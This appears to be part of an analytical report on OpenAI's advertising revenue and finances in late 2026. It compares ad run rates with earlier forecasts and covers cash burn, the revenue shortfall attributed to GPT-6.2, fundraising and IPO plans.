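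Digiday offers a path to $100 billion with a slower start. It begins with a $1 billion run rate in 2026 and grows by about 216% a year, so OpenAI would earn $3.16 billion in 2027, $10 billion in 2028, $31.6 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. A business with an annual run rate of $2 billion to $3 billion in December could plausibly earn $3.16 billion the next year. But revenue for 2026 is estimated at only $0.7 billion to $0.8 billion, and from there it would have to grow about 3.4-fold every year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original forecast. Digiday's path also leaves more than two-thirds of the $100 billion to be added in 2030 alone.

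OpenAI may now push harder for ad sales. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company wants employees to focus on short-term revenue rather than on adding users. Brockman reportedly told staff to prioritize a measure of future revenue, which would give them more reason to keep users happy than a short-term target would. The easiest way to meet a short-term target in 2027 would be to show existing users more ads.

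### OpenAI's finances in late 2026

Ads still supply a small share of OpenAI's revenue, about 4% at the pre-holiday pace and 6% at the Cyber Monday pace. These shares are based on the company's annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, a figure Forlini relayed from a Wall Street Journal report. They are approximate because OpenAI may not calculate its ad and company-wide run rates in the same way. Digiday described the ad figure in August as one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes the company-wide figure as subscription revenue plus a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year.

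OpenAI's total run rate was $25 billion in February. It had doubled by the autumn, then stopped rising. Landymore reports 50% growth between the second and third quarters, so the halt was abrupt. Consumers and businesses both spent less than OpenAI expected in October and November, according to *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026). The Journal's sources blame much of the shortfall on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model.

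OpenAI's total run rate of $50 billion was almost 20% below its internal target, which implies a target of about $62 billion. The gap of roughly $12 billion is at least four times the size of the entire ad business. OpenAI told the Journal, "Our advertising business is scaling rapidly," and pointed to new opportunities in cybersecurity. The statement about ads is accurate, since their run rate at least doubled in three months. But an extra $1 billion or even $2 billion is small compared with a total of $50 billion, and ads can't yet make up for weak sales elsewhere.

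Revenue from OpenAI's other products has more than made up for the shortfall in ads. EconoTimes reports that the company projected about $35 billion in revenue for 2026, compared with about $30 billion implied by the forecast it showed investors in the spring. Excluding ads, OpenAI is on course to take in about $34 billion, up from the $28 billion it had expected. Ads will supply about 2% of the year's revenue instead of the forecast 8%.

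Friar had made a similar point on 30 April, three weeks after the ad forecast leaked. Responding to reports of missed targets, she told Bloomberg that "we're beating our plan at the highest level" and that a young business was "not perfectly forecastable across every single metric" (*OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products*, 2026). Measured against the spring forecast, her first claim has held up for total revenue, but advertising was one of the metrics that OpenAI forecast badly.

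OpenAI's costs are growing faster than ads could cover. The company expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, more than it had planned and over five times what it burned in 2025. At that rate, the year's estimated ad revenue would cover about six days of spending, and the full $2.5 billion would have covered about 20. Landymore puts the operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion, nearly two-thirds of the loss for all of 2025.

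A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash or easy to turn into cash, it would last almost three years at the 2026 rate of spending. But OpenAI is struggling to raise another $20 billion, which would cover a little over five months. Faisal reports that it has reduced the amount it wants to raise and lowered the valuation it is seeking to $1.25 trillion. That is still far above the $730 billion valuation, excluding the new money, at which it raised funds in March, according to The Daily Upside. Growth has stopped, and investors are hesitating over a price that assumes it will be rapid.

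OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027. Shares in Anthropic, which has no advertising revenue, were trading 45% above their offer price in early December, suggesting that public investors will still buy shares in AI companies. But OpenAI relies more than Anthropic on users who don't pay, so its ad sales will matter more to investors.

### Whether OpenAI has changed its forecast

No revised advertising forecast appears to be public. When the run rate reached $1 billion, EMARKETER and Digiday still compared it with the April targets. The December reports on OpenAI's finances give no new advertising figure for either year.

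OpenAI has almost certainly lowered its 2026 forecast for ad revenue in private. The higher estimate of cash burn shows that it has updated its financial forecasts since the spring, and it can see from its own sales that ads will not earn $2.5 billion by 31 December. To keep that figure, it would have to expect nearly $2 billion in ad revenue in December alone, about eight times the Cyber Monday pace. OpenAI could lower the 2026 figure without lowering the one for 2030 by assuming faster growth in between.
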